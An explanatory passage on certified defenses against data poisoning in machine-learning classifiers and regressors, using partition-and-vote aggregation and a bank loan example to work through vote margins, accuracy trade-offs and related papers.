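The assignment depends only on the record, so adding or removing a record changes one part, one model and at most one vote. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "no default". One injected record can at most switch one vote from "no default" to "default", which narrows the lead by two. After 19 injected records, the vote is still at least 51 to 49. The twentieth could produce a tie, which Levine and Feizi break by a fixed order of the classes. The vote therefore withstands 19 or 20 injected records, depending on which class comes first.

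In general, if the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the prediction can't change as long as the number of added and removed records is at most

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The proof needs no assumption about what the false records look like, so it covers consistent poison. The bank can calculate the limit from the table it has, even if that table is already poisoned. If 19 of its records are false, removing them would leave the prediction the same. By contrast, the limit that Steinhardt and colleagues derived applies to average loss and says nothing about a single borrower.

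Altering a record counts as two changes, because it removes the old record and adds a new one, possibly in a different part. The 70-to-30 vote therefore withstands only nine or ten alterations. If attackers can change only labels, the bank can assign records to parts by their features alone, so that each changed label affects one vote.

Exact copies with the same label always go into the same part, so adding five of them can change at most one vote, whereas five near-copies can go into five different parts. Alparslan's copies also replaced five genuine rows, and removing those rows could change up to five more votes.

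The guarantee is easy to break by accident. Training must be deterministic, which for a random forest means fixing the order of the rows and the random seed. The models must also share nothing that depends on the data. If the bank standardised a column using the average of the whole table, one extreme false value could affect all 100 models. Levine and Feizi found and corrected a shortcut of this kind in the standard network code they used.

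*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data.

Accuracy suffers because each model sees so little data. Levine and Feizi measured this on images:

| Images | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy | Additions or removals that at least half of the test predictions withstand |
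|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 45% | n/a |
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93% | 509 |

(The last column counts only correct predictions, so it has no value where accuracy is below 50%.)

More models allow a larger lead in votes, but on the harder task the models became so inaccurate that the protection shrank. In a table of 10,000 loans with a default rate of 4%, each of 100 models would learn from about 100 loans, including about four defaults, which is very little data for predicting defaults.

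*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later tried to improve this trade-off by using each record in several models, and it obtained a stronger guarantee. There may not be much more to gain, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when the underlying models learn from as little data as possible.

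Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, tested voting among up to 21 random forests on tables with two classes. They flipped labels or changed features at random. Flipping labels considerably damaged a single random forest, while changing features had almost no effect. Even the smallest group of forests gave protection against flipped labels.

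This is encouraging, but random flips are among the weakest attacks. The proof by Levine and Feizi also doesn't carry over directly, because Anisetti and colleagues hash the records and then assign them to the forests in turn to make the training sets equal in size. One extra record can therefore shift others to different forests and affect more than one vote. Even if each added record affected only one vote, a unanimous vote of 21 forests would withstand only ten of them.

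For numeric targets, *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) replaces the vote with the median of the models' predictions. If 70 of 101 models predict a loss below 5,000 euros, 19 injected records can't raise the median to 5,000 euros or more, because at least 51 models will still predict less than that.

With 101 models, the new branch's 40 false loans would land in about 33 of the parts. The other 68 models would be trained on no loans from the branch and would predict its losses from those of other branches. Even if the 33 affected models all predicted 500 euros too much, the median would rise only to about the upper quartile of the other 68 predictions. This would largely protect the bank even if it didn't discover the fraud. But if the branch really lost 500 euros more per loan, the median would leave out most of that difference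 too.
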